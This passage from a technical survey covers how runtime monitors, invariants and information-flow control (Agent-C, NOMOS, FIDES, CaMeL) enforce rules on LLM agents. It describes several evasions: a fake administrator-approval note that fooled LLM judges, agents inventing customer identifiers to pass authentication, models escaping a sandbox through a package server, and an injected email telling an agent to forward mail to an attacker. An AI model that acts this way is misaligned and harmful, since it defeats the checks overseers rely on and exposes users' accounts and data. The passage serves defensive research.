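A monitor must also see every relevant action, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the definition of "send" has to cover them all. The OpenAI models that got online through a package server during a security test had found one such obscure route.

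Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to agents, whose monitors usually block a single action and let the run continue. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount per day to any one recipient.
- It must send nothing after the user withdraws its access.

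All three are safety properties. Ray proves that a monitor can enforce a safety property without disturbing acceptable runs if and only if it can recognize violations from the information it stores. For the second and third rules, the monitor needs a counter for each recipient and a record of the withdrawal. The first rule also requires a judgment about whether an email contains personal data, and the theorem assumes that this judgment is always right.

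The judge is often another language model. Ray tested 11 such judges on 35 harmful instructions, then added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. For eight of the 11 judges, the note increased the share of harmful instructions they missed by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Monitors can enforce more if they may hold actions back and release them later, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. This is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation can still arrive later. As Ray points out, a monitor that can only allow or block payments can't enforce this requirement, because it can't take back a payment it has allowed. A monitor that can hold actions back could report to the agent that the payment has gone through, wait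 for the agent to issue the confirmation, and then carry out both. If the confirmation never came, no money would leave the account. Databases use a similar method to make sure that a group of changes takes effect completely or not at all.

The method fails when the agent needs a real response from outside. For example, a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. The run must also keep reaching points at which everything so far is acceptable. Suppose a rule says that the agent must eventually close every file it opens. An agent that always opens the next file before closing the last one obeys the rule, but it always has a file open, so the monitor could never safely release the actions it was holding.

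### Requirements that compare several runs

Some requirements can't be judged from a single run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example of a service whose average response time over all runs must be below one second. One slow run doesn't violate this if enough other runs are fast. They call a requirement on the whole set of possible runs a hyperproperty.

Secrecy is often a hyperproperty too. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe an assistant that arranges meetings and may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, it is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. The runs are otherwise identical, and slots 10 and 11 are free in both. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but together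 they show that the choice depends on the secret. Someone who knew this pattern could learn about the interview from the offer.

Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor, however capable, can catch such a violation from one run without also raising false alarms. Any single run satisfies the requirement because it has no second run to conflict with. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore allow every run, including both runs of a violating pair.

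Nine language models also judged versions of the scheduling example. When they saw one step at a time, eight never blocked the violation in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked it in three trials, but it also blocked a harmless version in one. All nine reliably blocked an openly forbidden email. When they saw both runs together, eight caught the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick caught it in 17.

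The researchers constructed these runs, so the test doesn't show how often agents leak secrets in this way. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked none this way in 80 runs, which suggests a rate below 3.7 percent for that agent and task.

Blocking some runs can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. If a filter allowed only the runs that output the secret bit, the program would always reveal the secret, even though each of those runs was possible before. By contrast, removing runs never violates a safety property.

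Designers can still protect a secret by enforcing a stricter safety property. They could block every outside message after the assistant has read why the user is busy, but this would also block many harmless ones. A better option is to give the assistant a calendar that shows only "free" or "busy". The reasons then can't influence its offers, but the assistant also can't use them legitimately, for example to move a less important meeting. Tracking the movement of sensitive data is not enough by itself. The method in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), for instance, restricts direct data flows but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices.

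### Why a true statement may not be inductive

A safety property can hold in every run and still be impossible to prove directly by induction. If the property omits an important fact about the state, a permitted step may appear to break it.

Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, sets out the standard remedy. To prove that a statement I always holds, find a second statement J that meets three conditions:

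1. J is true at the start.
2. If J is true before a permitted step, it is true afterward.
3. Whenever J is true, I is true.

For the office agent's budget, I stood for the 500-dollar limit and J for the invariant that linked spending to the stored balance. Lamport notes that the invariants people care about are seldom inductive on their own.

Now suppose the office agent's owner requires that no customer data leave the company, and software scans each outgoing email for names and account numbers. The agent reads a customer's file and notes that "the bakery on Mill Street is three months behind on its bills". It then emails this note to a supplier, and the email passes the scan because it contains no name or account number. The requirement held until this permitted step broke it. A stricter scan of the text wouldn't solve the problem, because the same sentence could have come from a newspaper,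 so the software has to track what the agent has read.

It can record this in a variable R, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent reads customer data. The new rule is that the agent may email outsiders only while R is 0. J now has two parts: no customer data has left the company, and if R is 0, the agent's history contains no customer data. The proof has to check each kind of step:

- When the agent reads a customer file, nothing leaves the company and R becomes 1, so J stays true.
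- When the agent emails an outsider, R must be 0. The agent's history then contains no customer data, so the email can't leak any.
- When the agent reads any other file, R stays at 0. But the file might contain notes that another agent made from customer data, in which case the second part of J becomes false.

The proof fails at the third kind of step, which exposes a gap in the rule. One agent could save its notes in a shared folder, and another could read them and email them to a supplier. To prevent this, the software can label every file that contains customer data. An agent whose R is 1 then labels everything it writes, and reading a labeled file sets R to 1. If we add a third part to J stating that all files with customer data have labels, J stays true after all three kinds of step. The guarantee would still fail if an employee saved customer data in an unlabeled file.

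The software must store R outside the prompt, where compaction can't erase it. Once the agent has read one customer file, the rule also blocks harmless emails, such as an order for toner. A less restrictive rule would need a more detailed record, such as which data the agent used in each message.

Pandey and colleagues tested the value of such records with an agent based on Qwen3-30B. Its user had consented to limited disclosure from a calendar. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent's disclosures added up to more than the user had agreed to, although each was permitted on its own. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose made little difference, and there were still 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total disclosed prevented every violation and blocked nothing in 120 runs of harmless control tasks.

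Finding the right J is hard even for experts. Lamport tested three of his own old specifications that supposedly contained inductive invariants. The test starts from random states in which J is true and looks for steps that make J false, and it found such steps in all three specifications. But a test that finds no error doesn't prove that J is inductive.

Language models can now help with the proof. *Tether* (2026) describes a system that monitors agents and uses a policy of 24 rules in its experiments. A language model tries to prove by induction over the agent's trace that a policy like this one has the intended invariants, or to find a counterexample. It writes the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a flawed proof does not pass. But if the rule language is expressive enough, no algorithm can settle every such question.

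### Three tests for a safety requirement

A designer can use three tests to judge whether a requirement could become an invariant:

- **Recorded state:** can software compute from its records whether the requirement holds?
- **Finite trace:** does every violation show up after a finite number of steps?
- **Permitted action:** is there always some way to continue without a violation, even if it is only to wait?

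An enforcement layer that controls every relevant action can guarantee a requirement that passes all three tests. The table applies the tests to ten common requirements.

| Requirement | Recorded state | Finite trace | Permitted action | What software can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a spending cap | Yes | Yes | Yes, refuse the payment | The whole requirement |
| Authenticate users before giving access | Yes, from login records | Yes | Yes, refuse access | The whole requirement |
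| Get approval before irreversible acts | Yes, for listed acts | Yes | Usually, wait | The requirement for listed acts |
| Stay within granted permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes, refuse the action | The whole requirement |
| Remain possible to shut down | Partly | Yes, with a deadline | Only if stopping is safe | That the agent can't alter the off switch |
| Keep secrets from influencing choices | No, needs other runs | No | Yes, withhold the secret | That the agent never receives the secret |
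| Finish the task | Often | No | Not always | That the agent doesn't stop with work outstanding |
| Be honest | No | Yes, if beliefs were known | Usually, stay silent | That certain claims match records |
| Don't manipulate people | No | Not always | Usually | That the agent avoids listed tactics |
| Do no harm | No | Not always | No | That the agent avoids listed harmful acts |

Most safety requirements that can be written as invariants take one of a few standard forms. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces the written instructions for an agent's skills, uses three of them: a check must come before an action, the agent must fulfill a duty before it releases a result, and certain data must never reach certain places.

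Even these simple rules depend on who keeps the records. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, describes agents that got past authentication checks by inventing user identifiers. Login records therefore have to come from the login system, not the agent. Likewise, approval records should come from a channel the agent can't write to and name the specific act.

Shutdown combines several requirements. The agent must not be able to alter its off switch, which is an ordinary limit on permissions. It must also stop within ten seconds, which is a real-time deadline, so the switch has to work without the agent's cooperation, for example by cutting its access to the computer. Stopping can also do damage if the agent is halfway through moving a database. A designer could require that the agent never enter a state it can't safely stop in, but someone would first have to work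 out which states those are.

Honesty also fails as an invariant, but for a different reason than secrecy. An agent makes a dishonest statement at a definite step, so a finite trace would reveal the violation to anyone who knew what the agent believed. But software has no reliable record of a model's beliefs. It can compare the claim "all tests passed" with the test log, but it can't check whether the agent considers a supplier the best choice. A misleading selection of true statements would also pass every comparison with the records.

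Manipulation is harder still, because detecting it may require comparing runs. Suppose a sales agent mentions that stock is running low only when a customer seems anxious. Each message may be true and polite, and the problem becomes visible only by comparison with what the agent would have told a calmer customer. Ramnauth and colleagues also point out that the same reply can support one person and harm another, which makes it difficult to turn an instruction such as "do not escalate conflict" into a test that software can apply during a conversation.

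"Do no harm" fails all three tests. Software has no general definition of harm to compute, the damage may appear only after the run has ended, and sometimes every option hurts someone. Even a specific list of harms may need checks at different times. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb people who are resting. Software can compare the plan with the instructions before the robot sets out, but it needs current information to detect that one room is closed for a medical procedure, and it can check the robot's movements only while the robot is moving. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single check can cover all three stages. In their view, even Agent-C, a system that in tests fully enforced its rules on the order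 of actions, covers only the first.

### Why usefulness needs its own measure

An agent that does nothing never overspends, never leaks data and never acts without approval. More generally, making a rule stricter only removes possible runs, so it can't violate a safety property that the looser rule satisfies. Schneider mentions the extreme case of a policy that rules out every run. A safety score alone would therefore favor a monitor that blocks everything.

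For this reason, Ligatti and colleagues judge monitors by two standards. A monitor is sound if every run it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves runs that already obey the rule essentially unchanged. A monitor that blocks every run is sound but not transparent.

Ray's experiments show that this is a practical problem. In one test, 23 language models judged 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones. Ray used a statistical method to set each judge's threshold so that it would miss at most 5 percent of harmful instructions. Because there were so few harmful examples, the resulting thresholds made every judge block everything. When the limit was 10 percent, a judge based on Gemma 2 9B still blocked 78 percent of the ordinary instructions.

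Ray also ran an agent on tasks in which attackers tried to take control of it, 949 times with monitors and 949 times without.

| Monitor | Successful attacks | Actions blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | – | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The strict monitor prevented most attacks, but the agent completed almost a third fewer tasks. The lenient monitor reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

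Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray compared matched runs of 389 tasks with and without the strict monitor. In that comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor, but five succeeded only with it. Replaying old traces through a monitor would miss those five attacks, because they came from actions the agent took after the monitor intervened.

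## Rules enforced on the order and content of actions

Many company rules for agents specify what must happen before an action or what the action may contain. For example, a shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before reading the customer's orders, and it may send a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card. Both rules are safety properties that software can check from the trace and the shop's records, so an enforcement layer should be able to guarantee them. Researchers have mostly tested such enforcement on τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, in which an agent follows a written policy while serving customers of a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customers.

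### One tool call through Agent-C

The Agent-C system turns such rules into logical formulas and checks every tool call against them before the call runs. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* with a τ-bench customer, Sofia Li, who wants to return a digital camera and gives an order number. An agent supervised by another language model immediately read the order and disclosed its details without first confirming the customer's identity.

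Agent-C's rule for this case allows the agent to read an order only after it has successfully looked up a customer by email. The order must exist and belong to that customer. To apply the rule, Agent-C records each tool call in a trace, along with its inputs, its output and the relevant facts from the shop's records, such as who owns an order. The tool's developers supply read-only functions that fetch these facts.

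Leaving out the condition that the order exists, the rule becomes this formula:

for every step t that reads an order, there is a step s < t with found_customer(s) = owner(order(t))

Sofia Li's request then goes through the following steps:

1. The model proposes to read the order. No other tool call has taken place.
2. Agent-C fetches the order's owner from the records and adds the proposed call to the trace as step 1.
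3. It gives the trace and the formula to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. They can't, because the formula requires a lookup before step 1.
4. Agent-C discards the call, and the model generates another response. It asks for the customer's email address and then proposes the lookup, which is allowed.
5. The lookup returns Sofia Li's customer ID. When the model again proposes to read the order, the ID matches the owner, so the call runs.

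How the model generates a new call depends on the developer's access to it. With open-weight models, Agent-C can return to the start of the tool name or of a single argument and make the rejected choice less likely. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens, so with their models Agent-C has to discard the whole call and query the model again. In tests with the small model Qwen3-8B, redoing only part of the call used up to 40 percent fewer input tokens than redoing all of it.

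If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C replaces the call with one that only records an error message. Every step therefore follows the rules or does nothing, and Kamath and colleagues prove by induction that the trace never violates the rules.

Agent-C also accepts rules about what must happen later, such as closing every file the agent opens. For these rules, Z3 only checks that some continuation could still satisfy the rule. If the agent tries to stop while a file is open, the session ends in an error state. As the theory of monitors predicts, the software can detect that the agent hasn't satisfied the rule but can't make it do so.

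### What 100 percent conformance means

Kamath and colleagues ran agents on 165 ordinary tasks and 34 adversarial ones, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Agent-C raised the share of all tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The table shows the results for ordinary and adversarial tasks separately.

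| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With Agent-C | GPT-5 | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: followed the rules | 93.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Shop: also completed the task | 76.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline: followed the rules | 70.0% | 100% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Airline: also completed the task | 42.0% | 43.5% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial shop tasks: followed the rules | 23.5% | 100% | 70.6% | 100% |
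| Adversarial airline tasks: followed the rules | 47.1% | 100% | 78.4% | 100% |

A task counted as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. The guarded agents completed slightly more tasks by this measure, but they may not have reached more of their customers' goals, because an unguarded agent that reached the goal by breaking a rule scored zero. Smaller models gained much more. Qwen3-8B completed 11 percent of the ordinary shop tasks on its own and 42 percent with Agent-C.

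The proof already implies the figure of 100 percent, provided that the functions that read the shop's records return correct facts and no other process changes those records. The figure covers only compliance with the rules as written. For example, the rule for reading orders accepts any email address that leads to the right account, even if the agent guessed it.

Agent-C's handling of approvals has a similar weakness. Some actions require the customer's explicit consent, which Agent-C records when the model calls a special tool. If the model calls this tool without asking the customer, the trace still satisfies the rule. Concordat's rule for the simulated airline desk was stricter about consent, because it checked for the word "yes" in the customer's own message.

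### AgentSpec and the facts a rule can use

An earlier system, *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), has a simpler rule language. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, before every bank transfer, one rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or have the language model reconsider. The last is a soft constraint, since the model may still go ahead.

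With handwritten rules, AgentSpec intercepted over 90 percent of unsafe programs written by a coding agent. In a simulated household, it stopped a robot from carrying out any of the tested hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot's success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. But Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they then tested, so these results are weak evidence of how well AgentSpec would handle hazards that a rule's author didn't foresee.

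Kamath and colleagues also wrote the τ-bench policies in AgentSpec's language. With Qwen3-32B, agents then followed the rules in 84 percent of ordinary shop tasks and 79 percent of airline tasks, compared with 100 percent under Agent-C. In one adversarial case, a customer confirmed her own identity and then asked about someone else's order. AgentSpec let the agent request it because the rule didn't check that the order was hers. A rival team wrote these rules, so a more careful set might have done better, but the case shows that a rule that checks only the sequence of actions can miss violations in their content.

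Rules that check only the text of a tool call can be even weaker. *ActPlane* (2026) tested simple pattern matching, which some coding agents use, on 190 recorded traces. The pattern matching produced the right outcome in only 45.3 percent of them, by a measure that also counts whether the agent went back to following the rules after being blocked.

### When the checker is a language model

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about enforcement. The study tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. In some runs the model acted alone. In others the same model also served as a planner and as a checker that could reject each proposed action, with or without the written policy in its prompt.

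The checker intercepted up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions. Yet in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and domain, agents completed the task without any violation in fewer than 5 percent of runs. The designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the model alone, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. The planner accounted for some of the extra tokens, so checking alone would use fewer.

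Unlike Agent-C, the software carried out a model's last proposal anyway after rejecting three forbidden actions in one turn. This design enforces no invariant, because an agent can break a rule by persisting. But the exception explains very little of the poor result. It occurred in only 28 runs, less than 1.5 percent of those with a checker. When Sah and colleagues recounted those runs as failures, the success rate changed in only one combination, by a single run.

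A more important difference is that the checker was a small language model reading text. It sometimes confused the tools that confirm a customer's identity, which the agent may always use, with tools that change records. It also could not reliably tell whether an identifier came from the shop's records or the agent had made it up. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The shop's software accepted this, and the agent completed the task on an account it had no right to use.

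The two studies also counted violations differently. Sah and colleagues counted every invented identifier as a violation and found at least one in 94 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's runs in the shop. That is hard to reconcile with a checker that intercepted 94 percent of bad actions, unless the checker and the later audit applied different standards. Agent-C's rule would have accepted an invented name or email address if it matched the order's owner. Agent-C's 100 percent and the near-zero safe success in *The Verifier Tax* therefore measure different things.

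Sah and colleagues propose ordinary code that rejects any identifier the agent didn't obtain from an earlier tool result. This check could be an invariant, since software can compare each identifier with the trace. It would also have to accept identifiers the customer supplied, or the agent could never look anyone up.

Checks in ordinary code also take much less time and computation. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compared a language-model checker with their own coded rules on the airline tasks. The coded rules took about three microseconds per decision. The language-model checker required 347 extra calls across 250 runs and made the runs take 74 percent longer, but task success did not differ significantly.

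### What agents do after a block

After a block prevents an action, the agent still has to help the customer. Sah and colleagues report that agents succeeded after an intervention in at most 21 percent of cases, and almost never in complex shop tasks. These agents rarely succeeded without a block either. The success rate was 21.3 percent in runs with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7 percent in runs with only rejections, and 7.7 percent in runs with both. In a separate test in the shop, doubling the limit from 15 to 30 turns raised the success rate only from 3.2 to 5.2 percent, and extending it to 80 turns added nothing.

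Stronger models can make much better use of a block. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four checks in ordinary code for the airline tasks. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, the insurance and the time since purchase allow it. With these checks, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent for an agent based on GPT-5.2. On the 18 tasks where a check blocked something, it rose from 33 to 67 percent, and on the others it barely changed. Reddy and colleagues ran each task only five times and didn't repeat this experiment, but they found a similar gain with the weaker GPT-4o mini and confirmed that gain in a larger second test.

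Blocking helped because the airline's own software carries out forbidden changes without returning an error, so the agent gets no sign of its mistake and the booking ends up wrong. A rejection alerts the agent to the mistake, as a failing test does for a coding agent. The shop's tools already reject many forbidden changes, and the added checks brought no improvement there.

A rejection doesn't always lead the agent to a better plan. On one airline task, the same check repeatedly rejected the GPT-4o mini agent's actions, and the agent failed all five runs. Reddy and colleagues also let an action proceed if a check's code crashed, to avoid blocking legitimate work. This creates another exception to the invariant, so a designer who needs a guarantee would have to block the action instead.

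*NOMOS* tested a larger set of coded rules. Yu, Kim and Choi measured violations with a separate, handwritten set of rules, so the result was not certain in advance.

| | Changes to records that broke a rule | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% | 32.4% |
| Same, with enforcement | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| Shop, Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| Same, with enforcement | 6.9% | 47.8% |
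| Airline, Llama 3.3 70B | 86.9% | 18.4% |
| Same, with enforcement | 7.1% | 46.8% |

An agent can pass some of the airline tasks without changing any records. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to make the right change, while others require it to refuse a forbidden request. With enforcement, the Llama agent changed records only 28 times in 250 runs but passed 117 of them, so at least 89 of its successes involved no change. The shop is a better test of usefulness because the guarded agent made almost as many changes there as the unguarded one (582 against 611) and broke far fewer rules.

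These customer-service tasks are short compared with the rollouts of hundreds of steps that agents now perform. A correct rule holds equally well in a longer run, but it may block the agent's actions many more times, and none of these experiments measured how well an agent keeps working when that happens.

### Limits that several agents share

Agent-C's proof assumes that nothing else changes the tools' records, but a second agent could change them. In Sterling's example, two payments from a shared budget are each within the limit but together exceed it. Database researchers call this write skew, and giving each agent its own enforcement layer wouldn't reliably prevent it.

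Sterling encountered the problem while designing software for medical billing in Arizona. A state health program there limits how often it pays for a detailed drug test, based on how long the patient has been abstinent. A patient with more than 90 days of abstinence may have three such tests in 90 days, but a patient with 30 days or fewer may have only one every seven days.

Suppose a long-abstinent patient has a negative detailed test on March 23. On March 26, a cheaper screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. The billing agent still lists the patient as long abstinent. It correctly applies the rule for that status, counting two detailed tests in 90 days, and treats the new test as covered. But the positive screening has just reset the patient's status, so the program won't pay for a second detailed test within a week.

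In Sterling's design, called Agentic Redux, each agent sees only the part of the shared state it needs, and only a central component can change that state. Sterling calls this component a meta-agent, but it checks every proposal against a list of invariants rather than using a language model's judgment. It makes a change only if every invariant would still hold afterward. In the billing example, its check would use the patient's new status.

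Sterling proves that if the system's initial state satisfies the invariants, every state it can reach does too. The proof treats the answers of language models and tools as an arbitrary sequence, so it covers agents that are mistaken or controlled by an attacker. It relies on typed programming, in which the type of each part of the program determines what that part can read and change. None of the operations an agent is permitted to use writes to the shared state, so the agent can't bypass the checklist from within the program.

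The invariants themselves come from an ontology, which is a formal description of the things, processes and rules in a field. A human expert writes it. A language model then works out which agents are needed by grouping processes that use the same data, and it derives invariants from two sources:

- written policies, such as the limit on drug tests;
- conditions that must hold before a process can start, such as releasing a fix before publishing the details of a software flaw.

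An agent's own software can check an invariant that involves only that agent's data, but the central component has to enforce any invariant that involves data from two or more agents. Sterling suggests finding missing invariants by having an expert follow a patient or a software flaw through every stage and ask whether the rules block each change that should be impossible.

Sterling gives the first task to a human because language models reason well about an existing ontology but are worse than experts at creating one. The evidence that this division works is Sterling's experience with seven fields, which Sterling calls a small sample.

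### Who writes the rules and how often they are wrong

Yu, Kim and Choi give the most detailed figures on errors in rules written by language models. In their system, a model translates a written policy into candidate rules, which ordinary code then checks against the list of available tools. Defects would have kept 29 of the 79 candidates for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop from working as intended.

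The shop's policy, for instance, requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no agent could have helped any customer. The code repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. Another faulty rule would have required the customer's approval before the agent could even check the status of a flight.

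These checks are simple. The code tests, for example, whether a rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy it or refers to information that a tool doesn't receive. In a separate test without such checks, eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five shop rules could never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistake. The checks examine each rule by itself, so two rules can pass and still block each other.

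A rule can run correctly as code and still enforce the opposite of the policy. One telephone company's policy said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. A model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu, Kim and Choi found the error by replaying old conversations in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

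Missing conditions are harder to notice because they cause no problems in ordinary use. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules for Agent-C. The handwritten rule for the tool that reads a customer's profile requires the profile to belong to the customer the agent looked up. The model's version requires only that the lookup succeeded, so an agent could confirm one customer's identity and then read another's profile. Kamath and colleagues call both versions correct. In tests with Qwen3-8B on ordinary shop tasks, both sets of rules scored 100 percent for conformance and 42 percent for completed tasks, so neither score revealed the missing condition.

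In the tests of AgentSpec, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for the household robot and for self-driving cars. About 96 percent of the actions the robot rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 percent of the hazards. The driving rules prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios, while the handwritten rules prevented them in all eight. Newer models may well write better rules than o1, which dates from 2024.

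People also make mistakes when they write checks. Reddy and colleagues compared every action their handwritten checks blocked with the benchmark's correct solutions. The check on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but a check on baggage charges was right only 2 times out of 42. A check that is usually wrong is enforced as consistently as one that is always right, so it repeatedly blocks legitimate work.

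Most of the violations that remained under *NOMOS* came from rules that were missing or didn't cover every relevant tool. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two policy clauses for which the system had no rule, one of which limits where refunds may go. Even the researchers' handwritten rules didn't fully cover these cases at first, and the researchers noticed only when they compared the rules' verdicts with those of another language model.

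Some disagreements had no technical answer. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but it doesn't specify whether one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, so the airline has to decide. The unguarded agent broke the rules in 66.3 percent of its changes if each change needs its own confirmation, and in 36.8 percent if one confirmation can cover them all.

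## Rules enforced on the flow of information

Checking the order and content of actions still leaves an agent open to attack through the data it reads. In an indirect prompt injection, attackers plant instructions in outside material such as a web page or email, and an agent that retrieves the material may follow them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the most constrained kind of attack but a highly realistic one, because the attacker needs no access to the agent.

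Developers train models to ignore such instructions and add classifiers to detect them, but neither method is reliable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that defeated a combination of two trained defenses every time. Information-flow control uses ordinary code to label data by origin, track the labels as the agent combines data, and block any action that the labels don't permit, so it doesn't require the model to notice an attack.

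### Labels and the join rule

The office agent's variable R, which recorded whether the agent had read customer data, was a label with two values. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a system by Microsoft researchers whose labels have two parts. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data.

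These labels are ordered from less to more restrictive. "Untrusted" is more restrictive than "trusted", and a set of readers is more restrictive than any larger set that contains it. Any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label that respects the limits of both. An order is a lattice if every two labels have a join and also a meet, which is the most restrictive label that is no more restrictive than either.

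When an agent combines data, the result gets the join of their labels. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read a trusted budget, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read an untrusted email. Anything the agent writes from both is untrusted, and only Ben and Carla may read it. The model's response gets the join of the labels of everything in the prompt, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the prompt influenced it.

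Before each consequential action, such as a payment or an email, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. The policies combine two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** the model chose the action in a context that contained only trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

In the researchers' tests, a payment had to satisfy the first rule, while an email could go out if it satisfied either.

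As with R, the guarantee is an invariant. If the context is labeled "trusted", no untrusted text has entered it. An injected instruction therefore can't cause a payment, however persuasive it is, as long as the original labels are right.

By themselves, these rules would stop an agent from paying anyone after it had read a single outside email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables and shows the planner, the model that chooses the actions, only their names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. If the next action depends on the contents, the planner can query a second model, which has no tools. The answer also goes into a variable, but the planner can request a fixed format, such as yes or no, and then open the variable. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but a yes or no carries only one bit of information and can't contain an instruction, so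 a policy may allow actions based on it.

### One hostile email

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to ignore the request and forward the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. With FIDES, the run could go as follows:

1. The planner reads the request, which counts as trusted, and calls the tool that fetches emails.
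2. FIDES labels the text of the emails untrusted and stores it in variables. The planner sees names such as "email 1" and "email 2" where the text would be.
3. The planner asks the second model to summarize the variables. That model reads the hostile instruction and may even try to follow it, but it can only produce text. FIDES stores the text in a new variable with the join of the emails' labels.
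4. The planner calls the email tool with the manager's address, which it got from a trusted company directory, and the name of the summary variable. The context still contains only trusted data, so FIDES inserts the summary and sends the email.

The planner could also have opened the emails and written the summary itself, which would have made its context untrusted. If the hostile instruction had then led it to try to forward an email to the attacker, the call would have failed both rules, because the context was untrusted and the attacker was not a permitted reader. The summary could still have gone to the manager, but only if the manager was allowed to read everything in it.

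### Results on AgentDojo

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Some of the data contains hidden instructions from attackers. With GPT-4o and no policies enforced, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner that reads all data directly, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With policies enforced, no attacks succeeded against either.

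Two of the researchers' choices affect this result. They labeled a type of data untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels had no gaps that these attacks could exploit. They also inspected by hand the attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful, and reclassified all three of those against FIDES with enforcement. Across all planners, the reclassified cases included calls that the policy had blocked and attacks that only changed the text of an answer.

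The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments.

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no enforcement | 84% | 84% |
| FIDES, no enforcement | 61% | 78% |
| Basic planner, with enforcement | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, with enforcement | 50% | 61% |

When the policy was enforced, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. Hiding data in variables therefore recovered some of the tasks lost to enforcement. But even with o1, FIDES completed 23 points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Much of this loss was intended. For example, many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids for untrusted files. FIDES might also have completed more tasks if the tests had included fixed-format answers.

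### CaMeL and plans fixed in advance

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside data. *CaMeLoT* explains that a planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, and a second model extracts information from untrusted text. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these tags against policies at each tool call. The program would fetch the project emails, have them summarized and send the result, so the hostile email could change the summary but couldn't add a step to the program.

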